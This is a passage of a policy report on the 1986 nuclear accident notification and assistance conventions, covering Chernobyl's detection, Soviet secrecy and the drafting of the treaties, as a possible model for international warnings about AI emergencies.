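# The 1986 nuclear accident conventions as a precedent for AI emergencies

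## What do the two 1986 nuclear accident conventions do?

States adopted the two nuclear accident conventions in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Early Notification Convention) requires a state to warn other countries if it has a nuclear accident whose effects may reach them. The second treaty, known as the Assistance Convention, sets out how a state asks for help, who directs the foreign teams, who pays, and who is liable for any damage the teams do. Its full title is "Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency". Both treaties operate through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which groups them as the two "emergency" conventions.

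The duty to warn was a direct response to Chernobyl, where Swedish instruments detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* summarises the treaty as covering accidents that could send radioactive material across a border and be "of radiological safety significance for another state", a phrase the treaty does not define. An accident whose effects stay within one country is not covered, however severe they are.

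The Assistance Convention applies to more situations than the Notification Convention. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* describes a framework in which states cooperate with one another and with the IAEA to provide prompt help, even if the accident's effects don't cross a border. A state may ask for help with its own accident or with the effects of one in a neighboring state. The term "radiological emergency" in the title also covers accidents far from any reactor, such as a hospital radiation source that ends up in a scrapyard.

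The two 1986 conventions deal only with what governments owe one another once an emergency has begun. They contain no safety rules for reactors. Those rules belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and a treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, which a 2025 IAEA report lists alongside the two emergency conventions.

### Who has joined

The Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so on 27 October 1986. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987. The Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties to the first and 131 to the second. Four of the parties to each are organisations: Euratom (the European Union's atomic energy community), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The rest are states, so 132 states are bound to warn of accidents and 127 are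 bound by the terms for assistance. Five states, including Angola and Venezuela, have joined only the first.

Countries are still slowly joining both treaties. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined the two in 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, a government log of changes to the second treaty, lists no party newer than Kyrgyzstan.

Every state that runs a nuclear power plant is a party to both conventions. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists the parties to each convention and marks the same 31 on both lists as having at least one plant in operation. These states have nearly all of the 417 power reactors that the United Nations' *Atomic Energy* counts worldwide. The newest nuclear-power state, Bangladesh, connected its first reactor to the grid in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first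 nuclear energy* (2026). It had been a party to both conventions for 38 years by then.

Taiwan and North Korea are special cases. Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, is on neither list. It shut its last working reactor in May 2025 but may restart the Maanshan plant. Its regulator has finished reviewing a restart plan, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). North Korea has reactors and nuclear weapons but no commercial nuclear power. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists it among six signatories that never ratified, with Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Holy See, Sierra Leone and Sudan. On signing, North Korea declared that it would apply both conventions provisionally because nuclear safety was urgent. That declaration is forty years old,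 and its practical value is unknown.

### What escapes, and how it travels

It may seem odd that a weather organisation and a food organisation belong to nuclear treaties. The physics explains it.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms into lighter ones. Many of these lighter atoms are unstable and eventually decay into different atoms, giving off radiation. They normally stay inside sealed metal fuel rods. A radioactive release is the escape of such material into the air or water. When fuel overheats, the gases and the elements that vaporise easily escape first and travel furthest. Heavier material mostly comes down near the plant.

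Wind carries the rest as a plume, which may turn several times in a few days as the weather changes. Some of it settles on dry ground, but rain brings down far more because the drops sweep particles out of the air as they fall. A valley that had a shower while the plume was overhead can end up many times more contaminated than the dry valley beside it. Distance from the accident is therefore a poor guide to danger. To estimate its own exposure, a government several hundred kilometres away needs to know when the release began, roughly how much came out and what was in it, and to combine those facts with its own weather forecast. Early on, only the country where the accident happened has the facts about the release.

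Two substances matter most to a country downwind. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, meaning that half of it decays in that time. Less than a thousandth remains after eighty days, so the danger is in the first weeks. The thyroid gland collects iodine, and cows that graze on contaminated grass pass it into their milk, so small children who drink that milk are most at risk. Governments can take the milk off sale and hand out tablets of ordinary iodine, which fill the thyroid so that it takes up less of the radioactive kind. The tablets work well only if people swallow them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it, so they do little good if the warning comes two days late.

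Caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years, so after the same eighty days nearly all of it is still there. It is chemically similar to potassium, and the body takes it up and spreads it through the muscles. In soil it tends to stay in the top few centimetres, where it irradiates people from the ground and gets into mushrooms, pasture and grazing animals. Governments therefore have to work out which land and food remain usable, a question that can stay open for decades. Government responses to either substance are called protective measures, and they include evacuation, sheltering indoors, iodine tablets and limits on food. In the declaration it made on joining, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, the Food and Agriculture Organization says it is competent to advise governments on acceptable levels of radioactive substances in traded food.

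Accident reports often use two units, the becquerel and the sievert. The becquerel measures radioactivity, and one becquerel is one decaying atom per second. The unit is so small that a banana has about 15 becquerels, from its potassium, and reports give the figures for big accidents in petabecquerels, each a million billion (10<sup>15</sup>) becquerels. The sievert measures dose, which is the energy that radiation leaves in the body, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the exposed organs. Doses are usually given in millisieverts, or thousandths of a sievert. The average person receives about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources such as rock, radon gas and cosmic rays.

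The dose a person receives from a given number of becquerels depends on the substance, on whether the person breathes it, eats it or stands near it, and on the person's age. Milk that contains 1,000 becquerels of iodine-131 gives an adult who drinks it about 0.02 millisieverts and a one-year-old about 0.18. Two governments can therefore agree on how much radioactivity is present and still have grounds to disagree about whom to protect.

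### The IAEA

The IAEA's founding statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), entered into force on 29 July 1957. Its objectives are to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as the agency can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The second objective is the source of the agency's best-known work, inspecting nuclear material.

In a nuclear emergency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works through governments. It receives their reports and passes them on, and it can offer help or arrange it when a state asks. It cannot order an operator to shut down a reactor, or force a government to evacuate a town or report an accident. Nor can it make states join the two conventions, and its 2025 report records only that it "continued to encourage" them to do so.

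The two conventions rely on a clearing house for messages between states that have promised to send them. This is much weaker than the inspections that readers who come to these treaties from the debate about AI often have in mind.

### The INES scale

News reports on nuclear accidents nearly always give a number from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. According to the Hong Kong Observatory, experts convened by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency designed the scale. It came into use in 1990, after both conventions. Level 0 is for events of no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each step up the scale means an event about ten times as severe, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *The International Nuclear Event Scale*.

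The examples below come from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Level 4 is an accident with local consequences. At Tokai-mura in Japan in 1999, workers at a fuel plant put too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a chain reaction. Two of them died from the radiation, but the effects outside the site were slight. Level 5 is an accident with wider consequences, and the standard example is Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It got that rating mainly because much of the reactor core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, so an accident can be rated level 5 without radioactivity reaching another country.

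Two accidents have been rated level 7, a major accident: Chernobyl, which released 5,200 petabecquerels, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, which released 770. Both totals count each becquerel of caesium-137 as forty of iodine-131, because caesium stays harmful for much longer. Chernobyl released nearly seven times as much as Fukushima, but they have the same rating because level 7 starts at some tens of petabecquerels and has no upper limit.

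A country may issue a provisional INES rating in the first days and revise it later. The IAEA's leaflet on the scale says that any difference between the two ratings is then explained. INES is a tool for telling the public how serious an event is. No INES level triggers the duty to notify under the Early Notification Convention, which has its own test.

### Why people who work on AI look at these treaties

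Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but most do not concern accidents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern arms races, deterrence or the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control. Others propose an AI counterpart to the IAEA. An accident treaty is a more modest model, and the case for adopting it rests on the situation governments faced in the spring of 1986.

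AI systems run on computers connected to others abroad, so a failure or attack that begins in one country may do damage in several. The people at the source will usually know first, but they may prefer to stay silent because they are embarrassed, fear lawsuits or don't want to show a rival where they are weak. The Soviet government had much the same reasons for silence after Chernobyl. In 1986, states made it an obligation to warn of future accidents, at a time when none of them could be sure whether it would have the next accident or be downwind of it.

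Hatz also records the usual objections to nuclear comparisons: AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, AI is digital and hard to detect, and private organisations do much of the development. The first objection is weaker here than against arms control proposals, since a duty to warn does not require AI to resemble a weapon. The second is stronger, because Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout in its own air, but a data centre releases nothing comparable that would cross a border. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear measure would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is reasonable, provided somebody checks feature by feature where the comparison fails.

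In this report, an AI emergency is an event in which an AI system creates a threat of severe harm in more than one country that needs an urgent response. An AI agent that disables hospital computers across a continent would qualify. A biased hiring tool may do serious harm but would not qualify, because it does not require a response within hours. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. In many imaginable emergencies, such a company would know what had happened before its own government did. The 1986 conventions leave each country's domestic law to determine how an operator informs the state.

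## How did other countries find out about Chernobyl?

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public statement until Monday evening. By then, Swedish scientists had worked out that the radioactivity falling on their country came from a Soviet reactor.

### The first reports to Moscow

Soviet officials had radiation figures within hours of the accident. In a secret report that Saturday, the plant's director put the level in Pripyat, the town next to the plant, at 4 to 14 microroentgens a second at 3 a.m. (Bryukhanov, *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP*, 1986). An urgent message to Moscow from the KGB's Kiev office gave the same range (Bykhov, *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*, 1986).

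The roentgen is an older unit of radiation exposure, and a milliroentgen of gamma rays gives a dose of about a hundredth of a millisievert. At the reported levels, a person outdoors in Pripyat would have received a normal year's natural dose in five to seventeen hours. Finnish rules of the time required the authorities to warn the public by the time radiation reached 20 milliroentgens an hour, and the range reported in Pripyat converts to 14 to 50. The level had fallen by seven o'clock, and Bryukhanov described the situation in the town as normal.

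The reports sent to Soviet leaders were even more reassuring. Makukhin, a senior official at the energy ministry, wrote that the fire was out by 3:30, that staff were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate anyone. In his own report, Bryukhanov wrote that firemen put the fire out at six. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, were first told that the reactor was undamaged.

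A government commission led by Deputy Premier Boris Shcherbina flew to the site that day and found things much worse. The leadership then decided to evacuate Pripyat. Buses took away most of its 45,000 people on Sunday afternoon, about 37 hours after the explosion. They had 50 minutes' notice, according to Plokhy's *The Chernobyl Cover-Up* (2018).

### The readings on Sunday

The cloud reached Finland and Sweden that same Sunday, and instruments in both countries registered it. According to *The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities* (Sipponen, 1988), a device at a Finnish research station went off its scale at 15:50 Finnish time, and staff blamed a fault in the instrument. At 20:40 a military station at Kajaani recorded 0.07 to 0.1 milliroentgens an hour, at least five times the normal level. Nearby stations did not confirm the rise, so officers attributed it to melting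 snow, a common cause of odd readings in spring.

The Finnish warning limit was 0.07. An agency that measured more than that had to tell the other agencies, and the national radiation centre then had to tell the other Nordic countries. If military headquarters had applied this rule to the Kajaani reading, Sweden might have known on Sunday night. Headquarters alerted the radiation centre only after another station recorded 0.09 on Monday morning.

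Finland also had a civil service strike at the time. Some radiation and weather staff were absent, a forecasting computer was off, and telephone lines abroad were unreliable. Western journalists suspected "Finlandization", or deference to the Soviet Union. Sipponen calls this a misrepresentation, and the timing supports him. The Finnish radiation centre published a bulletin on the raised levels at 16:00 on Monday, more than four hours before the Soviet government admitted anything. He is more critical of Finland's ministers, none of whom would take charge.

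Radiation levels began to rise on Sunday at some of Sweden's 25 permanent monitoring stations, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). But nobody looked at the automatic readings until staff came back to work on Monday, according to American diplomats' cables from Stockholm in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986).

### Monday at Forsmark

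Rain over parts of Sweden on Sunday left radioactive material on the ground at the Forsmark nuclear plant, on the coast north of Stockholm. At about seven on Monday morning, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm there.

According to an hour-by-hour account from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, staff had found all three reactors clean by eight o'clock and had started checking the grounds. The contamination was outdoors, but the plant's managers still had to assume that their own plant was leaking. They told the authorities soon after ten, and at eleven they evacuated everyone they did not need, between 600 and 800 people depending on the account. The managers also put one reactor on two hours' notice to shut down, called on an oil-fired power station to replace it and gave notice that electricity sales to Norway would be cut.

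Before noon, the radiation institute heard of abnormal radiation levels at a research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast, and its counterparts in Finland and Denmark confirmed abnormal levels there too. A leak at one plant could hardly have caused readings so far apart.

A system that Sweden had built to detect nuclear weapons tests settled the matter. The National Defence Research Institute ran a network of sensitive air filters, and when it heard about Forsmark at 12:15, it analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of the different radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident. Caesium-134, for example, forms when caesium already in the fuel absorbs neutrons over months of operation, so used reactor fuel contains plenty of it, while a bomb explodes too quickly to make more than a tiny amount.

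The radiation institute also received wind calculations from the Swedish weather service every morning. These traced Monday's Stockholm air back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites as candidates, including Chernobyl. The institute had this result by about 13:00, six hours after the shoes set off the alarm. The air force then sampled the air at heights up to 12 kilometres to rule out a reactor-powered satellite burning up on re-entry.

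### The Soviet statements

Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked that afternoon about an accident, and their Soviet contacts said they had no information. At a press conference at about 16:00, the Swedish energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, avoided saying where the accident had happened, although her officials told the Americans they were already certain it was in the Soviet Union. At 17:30 Dahl telephoned Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and asked for help finding the site. Blix agreed to make inquiries, so the agency evidently had no Soviet report to pass on.

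About two hours later the Soviet news agency TASS issued a few sentences, which a newsreader repeated on the main evening television news. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) gives the text, which begins "An accident has occurred at the Chernobyl atomic power plant" and adds that a reactor was damaged, that those affected were receiving aid and that a government commission was at work. It does not give the date of the accident or the amount of radioactivity released, or mention that the reactor was still burning, that Pripyat had been evacuated or that the cloud had crossed a border. TASS also called the accident the country's first, although there had been a serious one at a plutonium plant in the central Soviet Union in 1957.

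The United States learned of the accident from this announcement. Poland was a Soviet ally, and the cloud had passed over its north-east that day, but Poles first heard the news from Western radio.

On Tuesday morning the Politburo received a fuller account. Vorotnikov (1986), in *April 29 1986 Politburo Session*, recorded in his diary that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed". That evening Soviet authorities publicly admitted two deaths and the evacuation of four settlements, and claimed that radiation had "stabilized", without giving a level. The same day the Soviet embassy in Stockholm asked Swedish nuclear officials how to put out a reactor fire, but could give no details. The Swedes suggested asking the British, who had had a graphite reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. In Moscow the Swedish ambassador handed over a long list of technical questions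 and got no answers.

The Soviet government's secrecy made even its accurate statements hard to believe. Its figure of two deaths was correct for the first day, but according to an American memo in the National Security Archive's collection, the whole intelligence community thought it "preposterous".

### From Blix's visit to the Vienna meeting

In the first week of May the Soviet government invited Blix to Moscow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets* reported that Radio Moscow was still calling the damage "insignificant", and TASS accused Washington of whipping up hysteria. After visiting the plant, Blix told reporters that the releases were far more serious than those of any earlier accident. The Soviet government also agreed to send the IAEA daily readings from seven measuring stations. About two weeks after the explosion, these gave neighbouring countries their first regular official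 data.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May, eighteen days after it happened. He said that nine people had died and 299 were in hospital, accused Western governments and media of exploiting the disaster, and proposed an international early warning system.

Soviet authorities then released some information about the accident while concealing other details. In July the Politburo publicly blamed "gross breaches" of the rules by plant workers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *'Gross breaches' caused accident*. In a closed session earlier that month, however, Gorbachev had attacked the heads of the nuclear industry and its scientists. A KGB document dated 8 July, published by the Wilson Center (1986), lists kinds of information about Chernobyl to restrict, including the number of people working in raised radioactivity.

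The Soviet delegation, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, gave foreign specialists the fullest account of the accident at an IAEA review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, four months after the explosion. Operators had been testing whether a turbine, as it slowed down, could power the plant's equipment during an electricity cut. To run the test they switched off the emergency cooling, withdrew nearly all the control rods and blocked signals that would have shut the reactor down. The detail impressed the audience, but the delegation put most of the blame on the operators and said little about a design flaw that could make the control rods briefly raise the reactor's power as they went in. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised their account of the accident to give the design more weight.

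### The delay in hours

Moscow time was two hours ahead of Swedish time and one hour ahead of Finnish time. This table puts the events on one clock.

| Event | Moscow time | Hours after explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 26 April, 01:23 | 0 |
| Evacuation of Pripyat begins | 27 April, 14:00 | 37 |
| First high reading in Finland | 27 April, 16:50 | 39 |
| Alarm at Forsmark | 28 April, 09:00 | 56 |
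| Swedish scientists identify a Soviet reactor | 28 April, about 15:00 | 62 |
| TASS statement | 28 April, about 21:30 | 68 |

If the Soviet Union had sent a message on Saturday morning, Sweden and Finland would have had about a day before the cloud arrived. They could have staffed their measuring stations over the weekend, kept dairy cows indoors, told people not to drink rainwater and contacted their citizens in Kiev. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant would not have spent a morning looking for a leak in their own plant when the radiation came from Chernobyl.

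The delay probably did little harm to health in the Nordic countries. Swedish officials never thought iodine tablets necessary, and Finnish cattle were still in their winter sheds. The lack of detail after the TASS statement arguably did more harm than the 68-hour delay before it. The reactor went on releasing radioactivity for about ten days and the wind changed, so countries further south had to make decisions about food and iodine without knowing how much radioactivity would reach them.

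### Why the Soviet government kept quiet

Confusion explains much of the Soviet silence on the first day. The early reports were wrong about the core, and even on Monday the Politburo had a poor picture of the accident. In its minutes, published in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), one speaker says that the cloud had spread 60 kilometres, another that it had reached Vilnius, more than 400 kilometres away, the day before, and a third that it was moving south and west. But the government must have known the accident was grave when it evacuated a whole town by bus, and more than thirty hours passed between the evacuation and the TASS statement.

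Routine secrecy explains those hours better. On the day of the accident, the KGB in Kiev told Moscow that it had taken steps to stop leaks and "alarmist" rumours, according to the Ukrainian Institute of National Memory's *O que o governo soviético (não) escondeu sobre Chernobyl*. Promote Ukraine's *Secret KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster made public* reports that the KGB had used similar language about a release at the same plant in 1982. Secrecy also slowed the local response. The journalist Vladimir Gubarev wrote to the party leadership that the radiation situation in Pripyat "was clear within an hour", but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

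There is direct evidence of a fear of panic, but it mainly concerns the wording of the announcement. On Monday Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked for a statement that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". Gorbachev and several others wanted to publish quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway.

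The minutes also complicate the usual story that Swedish pressure forced the admission. The Option Space, a newsletter that has studied Chernobyl as a precedent for AI agreements, repeats that story, but nobody at the meeting mentioned Sweden. The leaders seem to have decided to make the accident public before the Swedish inquiries reached them, partly because they expected foreigners to find out. Gromyko suggested telling "our friends", who bought Soviet reactor equipment, and Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first. Nobody proposed warning the countries under the cloud or the IAEA.

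### Whether the Soviet Union had a duty to warn

No binding treaty required the Soviet Union to notify anyone. The Bulgarian news agency BTA reported that the White House had urged it to "fulfil its international obligations", but the strongest legal basis for this was custom, the unwritten law that states build up through practice. Malone's 1987 law article *The Chernobyl Accident* cites the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

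The principle extends fairly naturally to a radioactive cloud, but it is much less useful in an emergency because it sets no deadline and does not specify which facts a government must share. Malone also describes how farmers and governments across Europe considered suing for their losses and found they had almost no way to enforce a claim.

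## How were two treaties agreed within five months?

Governments had discussed an accident treaty on and off for about twenty years before Chernobyl, and had twice settled for something weaker. By April 1986 the IAEA had plenty of agreed wording, but none of it was binding.

### The attempts before Chernobyl

From 1959 the IAEA had a plan for arranging help to any member state after a radiation accident. In 1963 it signed an assistance agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, an overview for the agency's bulletin. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a joint review by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, reports that work in the mid-1960s produced a draft worldwide agreement on emergency assistance. In 1967 the agency's Board of Governors, the member states that run it between its general conferences,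 gave the draft up as unattainable. The agency instead circulated model agreements that any two or more states could copy, and from 1977 several European countries signed bilateral agreements on warning and help.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 revived the idea. In June the Board added mutual emergency assistance to the agency's safety programme. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States later submitted a joint resolution asking the director general to convene government representatives "to prepare an international convention" on nuclear safety co-operation and mutual help.

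The Board's resolution of 24 February 1982 asked only for a group of experts to study "the most appropriate means" of meeting the need. Experts from 31 countries, including the Soviet Union, met for five days that summer and recommended a single set of non-binding terms. States could use the terms as a model for regional agreements, or adopt them immediately when one had an accident and another offered help. According to the joint review, governments saw the benefits of a binding treaty but expected it to take a long time, so they chose to write advisory rules first and perhaps negotiate from them later.

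Two information circulars followed. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984, INFCIRC/310) covered assistance. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985, INFCIRC/321) recommended warning neighbouring states "forthwith". Experts from 19 countries, again including the Soviet Union, wrote the second in May 1984, less than two years before Chernobyl.

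According to the meeting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the American expert at the 1986 negotiations said that the international community had not been ready for anything more until the last few months. The joint review mistakenly puts the treaties "some seventeen years" after Three Mile Island, when the gap was seven years.

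### The calendar of 1986

In early May, Australia proposed prompt negotiations on both subjects. West Germany called for special sessions of the Board and of the General Conference, in which all member states sit. In a television speech on 14 May, Gorbachev proposed an early warning system, which meant that the Soviet Union would not block negotiations. On 21 May, less than four weeks after the explosion, the Board decided to convene government experts to draft two treaties.

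Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, with representatives of ten international organisations. They elected the Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, as chairman, split into three working groups and started from drafts by the agency's staff. They finished ten days before the Soviet delegation began presenting its account of the accident to foreign specialists, so they wrote the duty to warn without full knowledge of the accident that had prompted it.

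The Board passed the texts to a special session of the General Conference, which met from 24 to 26 September and adopted both treaties on the last day. Two days before the session opened, the IAEA's *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session* (1986) explained that representatives who already had the power to sign could do so there immediately. According to a United Nations record, about 60 states had signed by the time the agency reported to the General Assembly late that year. Watanabe's lists for August 1987 have 68 names for the Early Notification Convention and 66 for the Assistance Convention.

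The drafters made it easy for the treaties to take effect. Each needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signature alone. The Early Notification Convention was in force a month after its adoption, so three states must have bound themselves almost as soon as it opened for signature. The Assistance Convention did not get its third consent until late January. Argentina's expert disliked both rules. He said that a state that signed without mentioning ratification would take on obligations by its silence, and he called the low number of required consents a "worrying indication of the interests" behind the treaty.

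Many governments could not give their final consent without a vote in parliament, so both treaties have an article that lets a state declare, when it signs or later, that it will apply the terms provisionally in the meantime. Van Gorkom asked governments to use this option, and some did, including North Korea.

### What came from the guidelines

Much of the treaties' content was already in the two circulars, with "should" changed to "shall".

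| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Treaties of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to report | One that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same words, for a list of facilities and activities |
| When to report | "Forthwith", if the plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities and the planning zone crosses the border | "Forthwith", with no link to a domestic alert |
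| Whom to tell | Neighbouring states | The IAEA and any state that may be affected, at any distance |
| Use of the information | Confidential | Free, unless the sender gives it in confidence |
| Contact points | Open day and night, with frequent tests and a solution for language problems | Open continuously |
| Joint planning and exercises | A chapter of recommendations | Optional agreements between states |
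| Control of foreign teams | Host state in overall charge, a leader from the sending side in direct charge of the team | The same |
| Cost of help | Host state pays unless the two agree otherwise | Sender may offer help free and must consider the needs of developing countries |
| Damage done by the teams | Sender not liable | The same, except for wilful misconduct, and states may opt out of the rule |

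Some of the changes were clear improvements. Under the 1985 terms, Sweden would not have been entitled to a warning because it has no border with the Soviet Union, and neighbours would have had to keep what they learned confidential. The treaty also requires more data. Besides the time, place and weather, the reporting state must give, as far as it can, the quantity, composition and height of the release.

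Dropping the link to a domestic alert was a step back from the guidelines. They had required the first message once the plant's emergency plan had called in the authorities outside the gates, an event that officials could not easily dispute. The drafters had good reason to drop the guidelines' other condition, which relied on planning zones, since no such zone around Chernobyl would have reached Scandinavia. But they dropped the domestic alert with it. The Dutch expert said that an accident serious enough to need extensive protective action outside the plant at home should automatically count as significant for other states. By that test, Chernobyl would have counted by the Sunday afternoon, when Pripyat was evacuated. He wanted the test written into the treaty, but accepted the text on the understanding that it was implied.

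### What the drafters dropped or softened

The negotiators put most of their effort into the scope of the duty to warn. Experts from Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted it to cover every nuclear accident with effects abroad, including accidents with weapons. The United States wanted a treaty about reactors and fuel facilities, and until 14 August its expert had instructions to oppose any direct or indirect mention of weapons. A working group had failed to agree by that evening.

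Several experts approached van Gorkom the next morning, the last of the meeting. He negotiated an extra one-sentence article under which states "may notify" other accidents, and the nuclear-weapon states accepted it. The experts adopted both texts that afternoon, although Italy said it could not join any consensus on the scope. India's expert called the treaties "flawed by congenital defects" but chose not to block them.

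Austria, Italy and Switzerland had challenged the threshold in a different way. They proposed that a state should also have to notify if an accident made it take emergency measures to protect its own people. Some experts replied that this went beyond the group's mandate. The Italian expert answered, with some justification, that the Board had asked for early notification of accidents "with possible transboundary effects" and had not mentioned their radiological significance. He said that, under the text as it stood, the state where the accident happened would judge both whether the release would cross the border and whether it would matter on the other side.

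The Swiss expert added that European governments had just interpreted the same international radiation limits in very different ways, and would do the same with an undefined threshold. He wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define it in uniform terms. Canada and Portugal also asked for a clearer definition.

The experts also considered an article requiring countries under a plume to send their measurements to the IAEA, which would pass them on to other countries in the plume's path. Argentina's expert called the article "vital" and said it was dropped because of a legal argument about overlapping information from two sources. The omission was strange in the summer of 1986, because the first public evidence of the accident had come from Finnish and Swedish instruments.

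Iran proposed mentioning advance emergency planning in the article on agreements between neighbours. The United States opposed it, even after Iran offered to drop the word "emergency".

Neither treaty covers liability for the damage an accident causes abroad. Austria wanted work on liability to begin as soon as the treaties were adopted. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but had a very large French plant near its border, objected more strongly. Its expert pointed out that a state could cause an accident, send help to a neighbour it had contaminated and then ask the neighbour to pay for the help. He thought it very unlikely that Luxembourg would sign the Assistance Convention. A year later, Watanabe's lists included Luxembourg only under the Early Notification Convention.

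Cost also limited what the treaties could require. The experts from Belgium and the United States said that neither treaty should require extra resources for the IAEA, and Brazil's expert welcomed the lack of financial implications. Sweden's expert warned that the agency would have more work and need strong support from its members.

### Whether haste made the duties weak

There are two possible explanations for the short timetable. The first is that most of the text was ready. The table supports this, as do remarks by the negotiators. Australia's expert praised the "invaluable drafts" from the agency's staff, and Austria's described the task as turning the guidelines into conventions. Four weeks would hardly have been enough for 62 states to write rules from scratch on who commands a foreign rescue team or who pays for its damaged equipment. The states either dropped subjects that had no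 agreed wording, such as military accidents and the liability of states, or took until the last day to settle them.

Having a text ready was not enough by itself, however. The IAEA had a draft in the 1960s and a proposal for a convention in the early 1980s, but governments pursued neither. This history suggests that drafting AI agreements before a crisis would help, but may not be enough to make governments act on them.

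A less flattering explanation is that governments hurried and so agreed to weak duties. The Austrian expert called the compromise "somewhat disappointing", and several of his colleagues said much the same in milder terms. Haste probably does explain the missing definitions. Van Gorkom called the treaties "a first step" and gave high priority to standard terms and measurements, which need patient technical work.

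Haste explains the weak threshold less well, because the phrase about radiological safety significance came from the 1985 guidelines, which were not written in a hurry. It also does not explain the exclusion of weapons, which was American policy. If anything, the deadline seems to have helped on that issue, since the American expert said it would be irresponsible to leave without the treaties that the public urgently wanted.

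Cameron (1988) offers a better explanation in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*. He calls the conventions a considerable achievement, but says they show how determined states were to keep control over nuclear matters at home. The proceedings support this view. France's expert said that a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information if its national security was at risk. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document of the Special Session* (1986) reaffirmed that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities.

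Legal opinion in the following years was mixed. Cameron cites a chapter titled *After Chernobyl: Has Anything Really Changed?* In a 1989 commentary that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted in their review, the lawyer Berthold Moser described the conventions as a considerable advance on earlier law, which had no arrangements for foreign help when Chernobyl exploded. He regretted that states could choose whether to report nuclear weapons accidents, and he wanted an amendment to settle whether "radiological emergency" in the Assistance Convention included harm from nuclear weapons.

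Haste was probably not the main problem with the text. Governments can amend either treaty by a two-thirds majority at a conference of the parties, yet after forty years the threshold in the Early Notification Convention still has no definition.

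## What must a state report, and what may it leave out?

The first seven of the Early Notification Convention's seventeen articles cover nearly everything a government must do on the day of an accident. The other ten deal mostly with agreements between neighbouring states, disputes, and how states join or leave the convention.

### When the duty begins

Article 1 sets three conditions, and an accident must meet all of them before a state owes anyone a message. To begin with, the accident has to involve something on this list:

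- any nuclear reactor "wherever located"
- any plant in the nuclear fuel cycle, such as one that enriches uranium or reprocesses used fuel
- any facility that manages radioactive waste
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste
- the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioactive materials for farming, industry, medicine and related research
- radioactive materials that power space objects

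The accident must also release radioactive material, or be likely to. Finally, there must be an actual or possible cross-border release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

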